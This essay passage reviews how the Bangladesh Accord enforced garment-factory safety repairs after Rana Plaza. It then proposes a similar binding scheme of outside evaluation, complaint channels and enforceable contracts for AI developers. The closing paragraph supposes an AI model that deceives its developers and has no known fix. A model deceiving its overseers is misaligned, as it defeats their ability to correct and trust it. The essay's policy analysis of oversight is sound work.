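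The Accord's promises were legally binding. If a union believed that a brand was not doing its part, it could take the brand to arbitration, and a court could enforce the decision. Two international union federations did this in 2016, accusing two brands of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

The Bangladesh Accord hired the engineers, so their fees did not depend on the factory. They also took their own measurements, which revealed defects that a social auditor who asked only for paperwork would have missed. In one Accord report, on a knitting building, they found a floor beam 275 mm wide that should have been 375 mm, and they used a scanner to locate the steel inside the columns. They told the factory's engineer to check whether the beam could carry its load.

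The Accord published its inspection reports along with each factory's list of repairs and deadlines, so unions and customers could see which factories were late. Workers could complain to it directly and confidentially, and they had the right to refuse dangerous work. The Accord also trained joint committees of workers and managers to look for hazards between inspections.

When a factory refused to make repairs, the engineers issued warnings. If the warnings failed, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from the factory. The threat was much stronger than an ordinary buyer's complaint because the owner could not simply replace one Accord brand with another. More than 100 factories lost their Accord customers this way. "There is no greater power than a purchase order", according to *Social audits in the textile industry*, and the Accord combined the purchase orders of some 200 companies.

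The brands had obligations too. The largest paid up to $500,000 a year towards inspections, and each brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through a loan or a better price. The brands also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. Without that promise, a brand could have protected its reputation by moving its orders to Vietnam, which would have left the Bangladeshi workers with fewer orders and a building that was still dangerous.

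### Repairs and results

By September 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. They called for the immediate evacuation of several dozen buildings because the structures were so weak. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections by 2018, and more than 90% by 2021. Its engineers returned to check the repairs, which makes these figures more believable than reports from the owners themselves.

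Progress was slower than the averages suggest. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and after five years fewer than one in ten had completed every repair. Owners left some of the most expensive work, such as installing fire alarms and strengthening columns, until last, so the unfinished 15% of repairs probably accounted for more than 15% of the danger.

Repair rates also don't measure lives saved. The economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with workers in other industries before and after Rana Plaza, and found that working conditions in garment factories improved substantially. That result reflects the combined effect of all the reforms of those years, including new government rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the Accord.

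The best experiment tested only safety committees, and with a different group of buyers. These were members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate scheme set up by North American companies such as Walmart and Gap. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with them to enforce the legal requirement for safety committees at about half of 84 factories, chosen at random. Compliance with the law improved, and the committees became slightly more effective, with no clear loss of productivity. These gains were modest, but the committees were also the least demanding part of either scheme.

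The Alliance also makes it harder to say why the Accord succeeded. It did not let unions take brands to arbitration, yet it too reported more than 90% of repairs complete by the end of 2018. Like the Accord, it sent engineers, published results and suspended suppliers that would not cooperate. Perhaps these measures accounted for most of the Accord's success, and the binding contract mattered less than its supporters believe. The Alliance may also have felt obliged to keep up with the Accord, in which case the contract influenced factories that it did not cover.

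The Accord's inspections also had a gap: they did not cover boilers in July 2017, when a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in its programme, and killed 13 people. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*, the Accord began a pilot scheme for boiler safety only after the explosion. The report also criticises TÜV Rheinland, which had inspected the factory too, for not mentioning the Accord's public findings.

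Some brands were also less generous than the agreement implied. The labour researcher Mark Anner found that the prices buyers paid Bangladeshi factories fell by about 13% in the five years after Rana Plaza, which left owners less money for repairs. In 2020 a new body took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh and gave factory owners seats beside brands and unions. The brands and unions have since extended the model to Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned.

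### An Accord for AI developers

Several of the Accord's features would be easy to copy. AI developers could publish the faults that outside evaluators found, with a deadline for each repair, omitting details that would help an attacker. The evaluators could then confirm each repair. Staff could take complaints to a body outside the company, under written rules that protect them from dismissal for doing so. This complaint process may be the most useful feature, given the dispute over OpenAI's three safety researchers.

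A developer could also make its promises enforceable without waiting for legislation, by signing a contract with an outside organisation and agreeing to arbitration if that organisation believed the developer had broken its safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI can mostly rewrite their voluntary policies when they choose, but changing a contract would require the other party's consent. Developers would probably resist such a contract for that reason, as many clothing brands resisted binding agreements before Rana Plaza.

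Paying for repairs is less of a problem in AI. Some factory owners in Bangladesh could hardly afford a fire door, whereas a leading AI developer spends billions on training.

The brands' power over suppliers is much harder to reproduce. When the Accord's members dropped a factory, they lost one of the 1,600 available to them. If five AI developers had equal shares of the market, customers who dropped one would lose a fifth of the market, and perhaps the only model that suited their work. The companies that sell developers their chips and computing power might have more influence. But Google rents out computing power and trains its own frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in AI developers, so all three would be poor judges of when to cut off supplies.

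The Accord also relied on engineering that was already well understood. If a column is too weak, builders can surround it with more concrete and steel, then calculate whether it will hold. Some AI hazards have similarly well-understood fixes. An evaluator who finds that hundreds of employees can copy a model's weights can tell the developer to restrict access, and check a month later. Inspection, a deadline and a second visit should work well for such faults, provided somebody has the power to require the fix.

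Nobody yet knows how to repair a model that might deceive its developers, or how to prove that a repair worked. An evaluator could report the danger, but could reliably recommend only isolating the model or stopping its use. The Accord's engineers sometimes had to empty a building too, but they could tell the owner what repairs would allow his workers to return. An AI developer might have to stop with no list of repairs and no restart date, so it would have far more reason to resist than a factory owner did. An AI scheme would need the most power over hazards with no known repair, and that power would probably have to come from a government permit rather than from customers.
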